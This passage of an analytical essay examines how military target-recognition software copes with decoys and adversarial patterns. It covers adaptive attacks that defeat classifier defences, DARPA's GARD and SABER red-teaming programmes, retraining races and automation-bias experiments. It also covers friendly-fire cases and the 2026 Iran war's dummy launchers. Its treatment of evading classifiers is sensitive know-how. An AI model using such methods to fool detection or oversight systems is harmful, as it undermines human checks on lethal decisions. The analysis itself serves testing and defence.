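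The results also depend on what testers choose as the unknown objects. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), the known images are radar pictures of vehicles. The unknown ones include vehicles seen by radar from a higher angle, ordinary photographs converted to the same format, and random noise. Success on noise is very weak evidence that a detector will recognize decoys. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a benchmark for ordinary images, groups unknown objects by how closely they resemble known ones. It also records whether a detector missed the unknown objects or labeled them as known ones.

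Designers build decoys to resemble known objects. If a decoy resembles a launcher closely enough, its point will lie among those of real launchers, and any threshold that rejects it will reject launchers too. The method works better on unusual objects such as the striped trucks.

Abstaining is worthwhile when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a further check. If an error costs $C_e$, a check costs $C_c$ and the label is correct with probability $p$, the classifier should give a label only when

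$$(1-p)\,C_e < C_c.$$

If an error is 20 times as bad as a check, $p$ must exceed 95 per cent. This rule works only if the classifier's value for $p$ is reliable, which it may not be when the enemy introduces something new.

In the earlier example, the classifier flagged 150 objects, of which 90 were launchers and 60 were decoys. If it abstained on 15 of the launchers and 35 of the decoys, the list would shrink to 100 objects and its precision would rise from 60 to 75 per cent. But someone would have to check the other 50 or risk missing 15 launchers. An enemy could add to this work by scattering 500 strange objects on which the classifier would abstain. At two minutes each, they would take an analyst nearly 17 hours to check. David Danks, a philosopher of cognitive science, warned in IEEE Spectrum that people may be unable to review surveillance data in such volumes.

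### Taking a second look

Patterns and reflectors often fool a classifier from only some directions, so a second look from another direction may expose them. This should help most against reflectors that an attacker has aimed at one expected viewpoint. According to Lemeire and colleagues, earlier simulated attacks on radar classifiers assumed the attacker could aim reflectors this way.

The attacker can also prepare for a second look. The four reflectors that Lemeire and colleagues arranged for unknown viewing directions still misled the classifier in 69 per cent of simulated images. If the looks were independent, the classifier would be misled on two in a row 48 per cent of the time and on three in a row 33 per cent of the time. Extra looks probably help less than this, because the same reflectors are present in every image.

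The software also needs a rule for conflicting results. If it labels one image "tank" and two "truck", accepting the single "tank" label will find more disguised tanks but also create more false targets. A full-size dummy looks right from every side, so a new angle adds little unless it reveals missing tracks or shadows.

A second look also takes time. A drone circling its target at 100 km/h and a radius of 500 metres needs about 28 seconds to fly a quarter of the way round. A second satellite pass could be hours away, and a launcher may have left by then.

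### Testing against an opponent who knows the defence

A defence can pass a test because the attack was badly suited to it. Most computed attacks calculate how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the classifier's score, then change the image in the most damaging direction. If a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of ten before the classifier receives it, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the calculation gives no useful direction and the attack fails.

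The deceptive images still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating a promising change to an image, then try that change on the complete system. Researchers call this an adaptive attack because the attacker designs it for the defence.

The best-known failure of such defences came in 2018, when Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They re-examined nine defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making it hard to calculate how to change an input to fool the classifier. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training did not rely on this effect, which helps explain why researchers still use it.

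Defences against printed patches have shown a similar weakness in more recent tests. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences using 13 attacks and 11 detectors, and found that adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass existing defenses". Complex or partly random defences held up relatively well, as did those based on properties that all patches share. The result for random defences is provisional, because some defences that failed in 2018 also used randomness.

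Zheng and colleagues also found that how accurately a defence located patches was a poor guide to its value. A better measure was how well the detector still recognised the object under attack. This fits military use, where the detector needs to recognise a truck even if the defence misses the patch on it.

Armies recover each other's equipment, and many defences rely on published methods, so an enemy may know a lot about a defence. It will rarely know everything, though, so a test that assumes full knowledge may be too pessimistic. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of overhead cameras unrelated to the radar work of the same name, therefore tests its defence against two attackers. Both put a patch on a car's roof, but only one knows the defence and the classifier's internal numbers. A buyer would want both results, since a large gap between them would mean the defence depends heavily on secrecy.

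*White paper* (2026), on bringing civilian research into defence, argues that validating a model under normal conditions provides no evidence of how it behaves when an adversary is present. It suggests using software to search simulations for conditions that make a system fail. Such software exists, but the paper lists jamming and spoofing among the next steps.

### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

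When DARPA (2019) announced its programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), it said that existing defences protected against specific, pre-defined attacks. GARD aimed to find defences that worked against broad categories of attack, and better ways to test them.

DARPA's *GARD* lists several public tools that the programme produced. Armory is a virtual testbed for running repeatable trials of defences. Other researchers began the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a collection of attacks and defences, and GARD developed it further. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how physical patches affect object detectors. Google contributed "test dummies", each representing a common approach to defence, for researchers to practise on. GARD's manager told Executive Gov (2021) that the aim was to help researchers understand how well their ideas worked and avoid common mistakes.

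The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for the 2024 fiscal year, when the programme wound down. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some tools to the Pentagon's central AI office. He gave no figures for how well the defences worked on a military system. GARD's testing tools are easier to assess and may well be its more lasting contribution. But one of them, Armory, tests defences against known attacks, according to DARPA (2021), so doing well on it is only a minimum requirement for a defence.

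DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), aims to test complete systems outdoors. It is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy to find weaknesses. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*) that earlier work had concentrated too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

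The programme has two main exercises, each lasting nine months and including four experiments. In one, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, gives the formula for the red team's effectiveness:

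$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack, expressed on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ add up to one. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 km/h, $P$ is 0.5. If $T$ and $C$ are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, $R$ is 2. If the team then finds a cheaper way to achieve the same effect and $C$ falls to 0.2, $R$ rises by 25 per cent to 2.5, although the vehicle is no slower. This would beat the programme's target of a 20 per cent increase by the third experiment.

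Including cost and time is sensible, because a cheap, quick attack is more useful in war. But neither exercise directly measures how often software mistakes a decoy for a launcher. A drone could fail its mission for many other reasons, so DARPA would have to publish more than $R$ for outsiders to learn much about target recognition.

No findings from SABER appear to be public, which is unsurprising because the program started recently. DARPA awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software firm Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes participation in field tests. SABER's plan allows four months of preparation before the ground exercise. If that period began in February, the ground exercise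 would end in early 2027 and the drone exercise at about the end of that year. DARPA's *SABER* describes the security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

American test guidance has a similar gap. In December 2024 the Pentagon issued a general manual on operational testing of AI-enabled systems. But Bastian wrote in slides from March 2025 that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams. Cybersecurity testers already had a six-phase procedure, which begins with understanding a system's requirements and ends with a simulated attack. Bastian proposes a matching procedure for AI. The Pentagon's office for operational testing is a partner in SABER, so the programme may eventually influence official guidance.

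### One cycle of paint and retraining

Retraining is the defence an army can use against a trick it did not expect. Zheng and colleagues collected 94,000 images with 94 types of patch, and training on them improved existing defences by 15.09 per cent on a standard detection score. In a war, however, the enemy can respond to the retraining.

Suppose one side paints its trucks with a new pattern and the other side's drones start missing them. All the figures in this table are invented.

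| Step | Who takes it | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the software is missing trucks | Drone force | 14 |
| Collect and label 3,000 images | Drone force | 10 |
| Retrain and test the software | Drone force | 5 |
| Send the update to the drones | Drone force | 1 |
| Notice that losses have risen again | Truck owner | 10 |
| Design a new pattern and repaint | Truck owner | 10 |

The pattern works for the first 30 days and fails for the next 20, so it protects the trucks 60 per cent of the time. If the drone force halves the time for retraining and testing, that share falls only to 58 per cent. If it notices the problem in four days instead of 14, the share falls to 50 per cent.

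People are slow to notice that software is being fooled because it produces no report about a truck it has missed. Analysts can look for missed trucks by checking a random sample of recordings. If the software misses 50 painted trucks a day and analysts check 1 per cent of the footage, they will find about one missed truck every two days. After a fortnight they will have about seven, which might be enough to reveal a pattern. But Danks warns that a sensor with its own processor may not keep the original images, which would leave analysts with nothing to check and no pictures for retraining.

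The truck owner has to infer the software update from its losses. Suppose it runs 100 trips a day and normally loses one truck a day, but loses two a day when the pattern fails. Over ten days it would expect 20 losses instead of ten, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. A smaller fleet would take longer to notice.

The truck owner could also repaint every 30 days without waiting for evidence. The drone force would then finish each update just as the next pattern appeared, and would never catch up as long as each new pattern was different enough. Repainting on this schedule costs more, and the owner may run out of useful patterns if the retrained software learns to ignore paint in general.

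The drone force takes a risk if it skips tests to save time. An update that finds painted trucks may also start flagging buses, or do worse on plain trucks if the new images outweigh the old ones. Testers should check every update against ordinary targets and civilian vehicles as well as the latest pattern.

### Whether deception becomes too expensive

Optimists expect that combining several sensors with fast classifier updates will make deception expensive. A dummy with the right shape, heat, radar echo and movement costs much more than paint, and the enemy may have to improve it after every update. At some point, the enemy might do better to buy another real launcher instead.

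Sceptics think that test sets can't represent an inventive enemy, because developers can include only the tricks they know or can imagine, and the enemy can look for others. A trick may also need to work only once, for example on the night the enemy moves its launchers.

The optimists have the stronger case on computed patterns, which tend to depend on viewing angle, distance and a particular version of the software, but the sceptics are more convincing about good decoys. If none of the available sensors records a difference between the dummy and the launcher, better training cannot help a classifier tell them apart. An enemy who knows that an attacker has time to use only one sensor can also build the decoy more cheaply, because it has to fool only that sensor.

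Repeated blind trials would help settle the matter. A red team would get a fixed budget and a month to build new decoys, hidden from the software's developers, who would update the software after each round. The key measure is precision on the first day of a round, before the developers retrain the software on the new decoys. If it rises from round to round, or if the red team has to spend more to achieve the same effect, the optimists are right. If it keeps falling to the same low level even though the software handles all the old decoys well, the evidence favours the sceptics.

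Wartime records could provide a similar test. An army would compare the software's labels just before and after the enemy introduced a new deception method, using wreckage or captured equipment to establish what the objects were. It would also need to check a sample of the objects the software had rejected, because checking only the targets it attacked would not uncover launchers the software had missed.

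## How well people check a machine's classification

Armed forces usually rely on a person to catch the decoys that a classifier classifies as real. How well the person does this depends largely on whether they can examine the object themselves.

### When a person adds an independent check

A striped truck may confuse software, but someone watching the drone's video can see that it is a truck. The person and the software interpret the same picture differently, so they tend to make different mistakes. When a radar picks up a false echo, the operator sees only a symbol with a position, a speed and perhaps a label, all supplied by the deceived system. The operator can judge whether the symbol's behavior is plausible, but has no other view of the supposed object.

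*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a sonar experiment in which trained military personnel accepted roughly 78 per cent of correct cues and 27 per cent of false ones. In the earlier example, software flagged 90 launchers and 60 decoys, a precision of 60 per cent. If reviewers who can study the images approved launchers and decoys at the rates in the experiment, about 70 launchers and 16 decoys would remain. Precision would rise to 81 per cent, but the reviewers would have dismissed 20 real launchers.

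Reviewers who see only symbols can't tell launchers from decoys. If they approve 78 per cent of each, they keep about 70 launchers and 47 decoys. Launchers still make up 60 per cent of the approved targets, as before the review, but the reviewers have rejected 20 real launchers, so the force would have done better without the review.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They practised on five images and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten more, with parts of the aircraft hidden.

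After most answers, participants received advice and could change their minds. The experimenters told participants that the advice came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points, and harder images raised it by about 3.5. Skill had a larger effect. People who got every practice image wrong changed their answers in over 25 per cent of the rounds with an algorithm, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right.

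Participants who changed their answers weren't necessarily showing automation bias, because the advice was sometimes correct. Many also had good reason to take advice, since the average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice images right, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure harmful reliance, they used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

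Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. These rates still understate the effect, because wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and the public 52 per cent. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, wrong advice overturned roughly 11 per cent of the cadets' correct answers and 35 per cent of the public's.

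Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the problem, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and had nothing to change. Random advice should contradict a person's first answer about half the time, but the study counts 1,592 rounds for the public, which is close to the total number of easier rounds in which an algorithm gave any advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 of conditions = 1,560).

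### When nobody can look again

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants had to rely on memory. They saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They received no feedback during the task on whether they had been right.

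| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had warned participants that it could make mistakes. Its humanlike appearance made little difference, since participants still changed 65.1 per cent of the answers that a machine disputed in a plain text box. When the robot agreed with them, participants became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was not evidence that they were right.

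Some of these reversals were reasonable. People who reversed their decisions had started out less confident than those who didn't, and they didn't know that the robot was guessing. They were in a similar position to a radar operator who cannot recover the original evidence and has only the machine's classification. The higher reversal rates suggest that people resist bad advice better when they can check a picture, but the two sets of experiments differed in many other ways. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task did not imitate real military procedures, and they did not recruit military specialists.

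None of these experiments included an enemy. The wrong advice came at random, whereas a good decoy gives the software and the person the same false evidence. A reviewer who catches random errors fairly well may do much worse against a dummy launcher.

### Rare targets and repeated false alarms

Smith and colleagues tested 36 active-duty personnel who had trained to search sonar images of the seabed for underwater threats. Real searches are monotonous, and an operator may find nothing in an entire set of images. Each simulated search, however, contained five objects of the main target type. Software drew a dashed circle around anything it classified as one of these, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The software's error rates are secret, but the team set them to match those of equipment in service.

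Rested operators accepted about 27 per cent of the software's false circles and rejected about 22 per cent of its correct ones. They found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with the software and 78.7 per cent without it, which is no measurable gain. After a night without sleep, they made both errors about as often, but their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. This could affect real missions, because the navy uses confidence ratings to decide what to send to inspect or destroy an object.

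Accepting a false target and rejecting a real one need different remedies. People tend to accept false targets when the software has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An enemy could exploit this by keeping a new decoy hidden until operators trust the software.

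After a run of false alarms, people make the opposite error, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Smith and colleagues cite a simulated drone task in which people responded more slowly or less accurately to alerts from a system that often raised false ones. In another experiment, people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even though it made none on hard ones.

The enemy can cause this error with large numbers of crude decoys. In the launcher example, reviewers who had grown suspicious might approve only 40 per cent of the launchers and 10 per cent of the decoys. They would keep 36 launchers and 6 decoys, a precision of 86 per cent. This is higher than the earlier 81 per cent, but 54 of the 90 launchers the software found would escape.

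*Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against AI advisers, argues that such attacks limit themselves because people stop relying on a model that is often wrong, so the attack no longer influences their decisions. This holds if the enemy wants people to accept false targets, but not if it wants them to ignore a true warning, because their loss of trust then serves the enemy's aim.

Obvious false alarms may help reviewers. In a luggage-screening experiment that Smith and colleagues cite, people detected threats more accurately when the software's false alarms marked objects that looked clearly different from the threats. A false alarm caused by a dummy that closely resembles a launcher would not have this benefit.

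People give up a search sooner when they rarely find a target. They may also check only the objects that the software has marked, assuming it found everything. They would then overlook a camouflaged launcher that the software missed. The aircraft experiments could not measure this error, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a US military news story, investigators for US Central Command found that the aircraft's identification transponder, which answers coded radio signals from friendly forces, had failed. The Patriot system misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes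 in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were under attack. The investigators concluded that the battery's crew had followed existing procedures.

The Patriot crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the contact was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). They could not see the aircraft. Patriot operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, MIT Technology Review explained.

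The missing reply was weak evidence that the contact was a missile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not reply either. In a hypothetical case where 50 friendly aircraft approach a battery for every hostile missile, and 2 per cent of the aircraft have a faulty transponder, half of the contacts that do not reply would be friendly.

Another Patriot battery shot down an American fighter in April and killed its pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, examined all three cases. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the board still called the Patriot a "substantial success" because it appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The crews therefore had some reason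 to trust it.

The board concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the failure to combine data from the Patriot radar and other sensors. Those two faults limit what greater human control could have achieved, because a crew with the same icon and the same missing reply would have had little to check, even with more time. The board, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, wrote that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled by the lack of a robust fix.

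Similar accidents still happen. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the US Navy shot down one of its own F/A-18 fighters, and that a Navy investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

### Correct data on the USS Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had correct information and misread it. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. Jatho and Kroll instead blame a mix-up over track identifiers.

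The two accounts place the mistake at different points and suggest different remedies. Training people to trust an accurate system might prevent the first mistake, but it could make the second worse, because in the second account the crew acted on an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. A display that marked the contact under discussion on everyone's screen would be more useful for preventing the second mistake.

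### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Early on 2 March 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks on Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command called it an apparent friendly-fire incident and said the attacks involved Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. Iran claimed to have shot down the jets, but General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said enemy fire had not caused the losses, according to NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*.

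Early statements referred to Kuwaiti air defences without naming the weapon. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles at the jets. Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* says the newspaper relied on three people familiar with the investigation's first findings, and that Reuters could not verify the account. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), a third-hand version, adds that Kuwaiti forces were on maximum alert and declared the F-15Es hostile when they appeared on radar. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

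It is unclear whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. A former US Air Force pilot quoted by NDTV found the incident "perplexing" because an F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. He added that a silent transponder alone would not justify firing at jets that showed no hostile intent.

*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that data from the US Congressional Research Service still attributed the losses to friendly fire in September 2026. No public inquiry has explained what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or heard, and no public evidence connects the mistake with AI or spoofing. Misidentification under attack is the best description for now. Radar recordings and transponder logs could narrow down the cause. If the F-15Es replied correctly and the pilot's display showed the reply, investigators would look at the pilot and his orders. If the jets sent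 no reply, the case would resemble the Tornado's.

### Explanations, confidence displays and training

One common proposal is to show reviewers a heatmap of the parts of an image that influenced the software's label. This helps little against a good dummy, because the software would highlight the dummy's convincing wheels and launch tubes. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, warns that a plausible heatmap does not prevent people from relying too much on the software. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that designs work best when they get people to verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or demand a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust.

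Information about the software's reliability affects some groups more than others. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the young public sample. Kahn and colleagues count the cadets' response as good calibration, and outside the laboratory it often would be. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description made the cadets more willing to follow advice that was no more accurate. A new decoy could have the same effect in war by making an accurate test record out of date. A displayed score can mislead in the same way, as with the overconfident US Air Force program.

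The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. The cadets made fewer harmful changes than the public, even after the researchers allowed for practice scores and experience with AI. But people were not randomly assigned to West Point, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the public, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap.

People with some background in AI may also defer to an algorithm more than people with little or none. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, the estimated chance that people would change their answer on an algorithm's advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. If the pattern is causal, a short introductory course could make operators more likely to defer to the software. The 16 per cent estimate is uncertain because few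 participants had that much background. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overreliance. But participants in the aircraft and drone experiments gave an answer before they heard the advice, and many still abandoned it. Recording the first answer is still useful. The thyroid review recommends storing the person's first decision, the machine's result and the final decision, which makes it possible to count how often the machine's result turned a right answer into a wrong one.

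Such a count requires knowing what the object really was, which is often impossible in war. A force could instead slip recordings of known launchers and decoys into its reviewers' normal work and tell them the answers afterwards. The recordings would have to stay separate from live targeting so that nobody fired at a recorded target. These tests would give reviewers regular practice with rare targets and measure both errors separately.

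The same method could compare different displays. One group of reviewers would see only symbols, a second would also see the original sensor image, and a third would see both, plus a report from a different type of sensor. The decoys should be new to both the software and the reviewers. If a group approved decoys at the same rate as real launchers, its review would not improve the precision of the target list.

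## What doubtful targets demand of commanders

Reviewers can improve a target list only if they have time to study it. Suppose software sends 60 candidates an hour to three reviewers, who each spend four minutes on a candidate. Together they clear 45 an hour, so the backlog grows by 15 an hour. After two hours, 30 candidates are waiting and a new arrival waits 40 minutes. After an eight-hour shift, 120 are waiting and the delay is two hours and 40 minutes, by which time a mobile launcher may be far away. The reviewers could start with the newest candidates, but then they would never get to the oldest.

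### Ways to clear the backlog

A commander can add staff, shorten the reviews, set a stricter threshold or let the software approve some targets itself. To compare these choices, assume that 60 per cent of the candidates are real, as in the earlier launcher example, so that each hour brings 36 launchers and 24 decoys. Reviewers who take four minutes approve 78 per cent of the launchers and 27 per cent of the decoys, the rates from the sonar experiment. If they take three minutes, assume they approve 40 per cent of the decoys. The stricter threshold, also from the launcher example, would send reviewers 20 launchers and 6 decoys an hour.

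| Choice | Launchers approved per hour | Decoys approved per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, four minutes each (backlog grows) | 21 | 5 |
| A fourth reviewer | 28 | 6 |
| Three reviewers, three minutes each | 28 | 10 |
| Stricter threshold | 16 | 2 |
| Software approves whatever the three reviewers cannot reach | 30 | 11 |

Four reviewers can clear exactly 60 candidates an hour, which leaves no spare capacity. Because candidates arrive irregularly, reviewers lose time in quiet spells that they can't recover in busy ones. A fifth reviewer solves this. If arrivals and review times vary at random, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two minutes with five reviewers. Staffing the two extra posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts requires six more trained people, plus some reserves.

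The stricter threshold is the cheapest and approves the fewest decoys, but 16 launchers an hour never reach a reviewer, and the reviewers are idle more than 40 per cent of the time. A threshold that sent them just under 45 candidates an hour would make better use of them.

The force strikes the most launchers if it lets the software approve the excess candidates. Compared with adding a fourth reviewer, this option approves about two more launchers and four more decoys each hour. The force might accept losing four missiles an hour to inflatable dummies in a desert, but if some of the false targets are civilian lorries, the strikes will kill people. Limiting the software to the highest-scoring candidates would not keep out good decoys.

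The enemy can also affect the backlog. If it puts out enough decoys to add 15 candidates an hour, a team of four is in the same position as the earlier team of three.

### The pace of targeting in Iran

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, or about 42 an hour. They had help from the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to assist with targeting.

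Target counts for the following weeks differ somewhat. O'Connor gives 13,000 in the first month. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, gives more than 13,000 in 38 days. Daily News Egypt's *Iran rehabilitates missile sites within hours of strikes, US intelligence says* cites a Pentagon briefing that put the total at 11,000 over five weeks. These totals work out to roughly 310 to 430 targets a day.

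Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to check that the targets were legitimate. He gave no review times, and the number of strikes isn't enough to calculate them. Spending four minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 67 hours of work, which a dozen people could do in under six hours. Checking whether a building is still used as an old record says might take four hours, so 1,000 buildings would take 500 people an eight-hour shift. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets well in advance, so they could have spread such checks over months. But reviewers must also have rejected some candidates, which the strike count leaves out.

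Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that AI had cut processes from hours or days to seconds. That mostly applies to producing a recommendation. How long it takes to check one depends on the evidence, and consulting a second sensor or phoning another unit takes as long as before.

Speed is also worth more for threat warnings than for target recommendations, because a crew that reacts to a false warning has only flown a detour, while acting on a false target recommendation can't be undone. The Washington Institute cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said that threat intelligence now reaches a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

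Analysts and commanders disagree about whether the pace brought military success. Cooper said the United States had achieved its objectives in under 40 days. By July, he was telling Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted, according to Axios reporting that O'Connor cites. But Iran was still attacking in November. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, counts the campaign as another failure of strategic air power. Feldstein's explanation is that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

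### Dummy launchers and the count of damage

Three days into the war, Cooper said his forces were hunting Iran's "last remaining" ballistic missile launchers, as To Vima's *Iran's underground missile cities have become one of its biggest vulnerabilities* reports. But a month later, on 3 April, the New York Times reported that Iran had deployed many decoys, including dummy launchers, and that American intelligence analysts did not know how many of the launchers they had counted as hit were real. The Zambian Observer's *U.S. Intelligence* and Daily News Egypt both summarise the report.

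The decoys were only part of the difficulty. Officials admitted that their pre-war estimates of Iran's launchers were imprecise, especially for those in caves and bunkers. Iran could also dig out buried launchers and return them to service, sometimes within hours of a strike.

These uncertainties add up. In an invented example, a force believes that the enemy began with 300 to 400 launchers, and it has recorded 200 as destroyed. If 40 to 80 per cent of those were real, it has destroyed 80 to 160, and the enemy has 140 to 320 left. An optimistic staff that takes the lower starting figure and counts every hit as real would report 100 left. The enemy could therefore have more than three times the reported number.

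American officials also pointed to the number of missiles Iran fired, and the White House said missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 per cent. This measure has the advantage that a dummy cannot launch anything. But launches can fall for reasons other than the loss of launchers. US agencies believed Iran was hiding launchers for later use, and former officials said disputes inside the Iranian government made large salvos hard to coordinate. CNN reported that about half of the launchers had survived, which officials said was consistent with intelligence estimates.

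Later assessments moved further from the early claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a New York Times article from May, reports that Iran had operational access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz and had regained access to roughly 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities. These figures are better evidence of repair than of decoy use, since a reopened tunnel may contain few launchers or many.

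NATO had similar trouble after its 1999 air campaign in Kosovo. At the end of the war, the Pentagon claimed to have destroyed about 120 Serbian tanks. NATO reduced this to 93 after a review that September. In May 2000, Newsweek reported that US Air Force investigators on the ground had confirmed only 14. The Serbs had used decoys, but they could also have towed away damaged tanks before the investigators arrived, so the difference between 93 and 14 doesn't show how many decoys NATO hit. The investigators could inspect the wrecks in person, which American analysts cannot do in Iran.

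### Deception and other causes of error

Commanders who know that the enemy uses decoys may blame decoys for mistakes with other causes. In the worst known targeting error of the Iran war, a strike on the first day hit a girls' school in the southern city of Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Officials quoted in the American press have confirmed US involvement, and O'Connor writes that the reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. According to InoSMI (2026), a Russian site that translates foreign journalism, the Pentagon received a warning about inaccurate data before the strike, and an analyst's remark went unheeded.

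None of these accounts suggests that Iran planted false evidence at Minab. Target records can become wrong simply because they are old. If 2 per cent of the buildings on a target list change their use each year, a ten-year-old list of 1,000 buildings has about 180 wrong entries. Software that reads the list faster will reach those entries sooner. AI's role at Minab is less clear, because "over-reliance" could mean that software chose the target or only that people did not check its output carefully enough.

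The table separates the main causes, because a check that catches one may do nothing about another.

| Cause of a wrong target | Evidence that would point to it | Check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A dummy or a transmitter at the site | A different type of sensor |
| Outdated record | Older images that fit the record | A recent image |
| Ordinary misclassification | The same error on similar objects elsewhere | A reviewer who sees the original image |
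| Wrong inference about a real object | A correct label but a mistaken account of who was using it | Longer observation |
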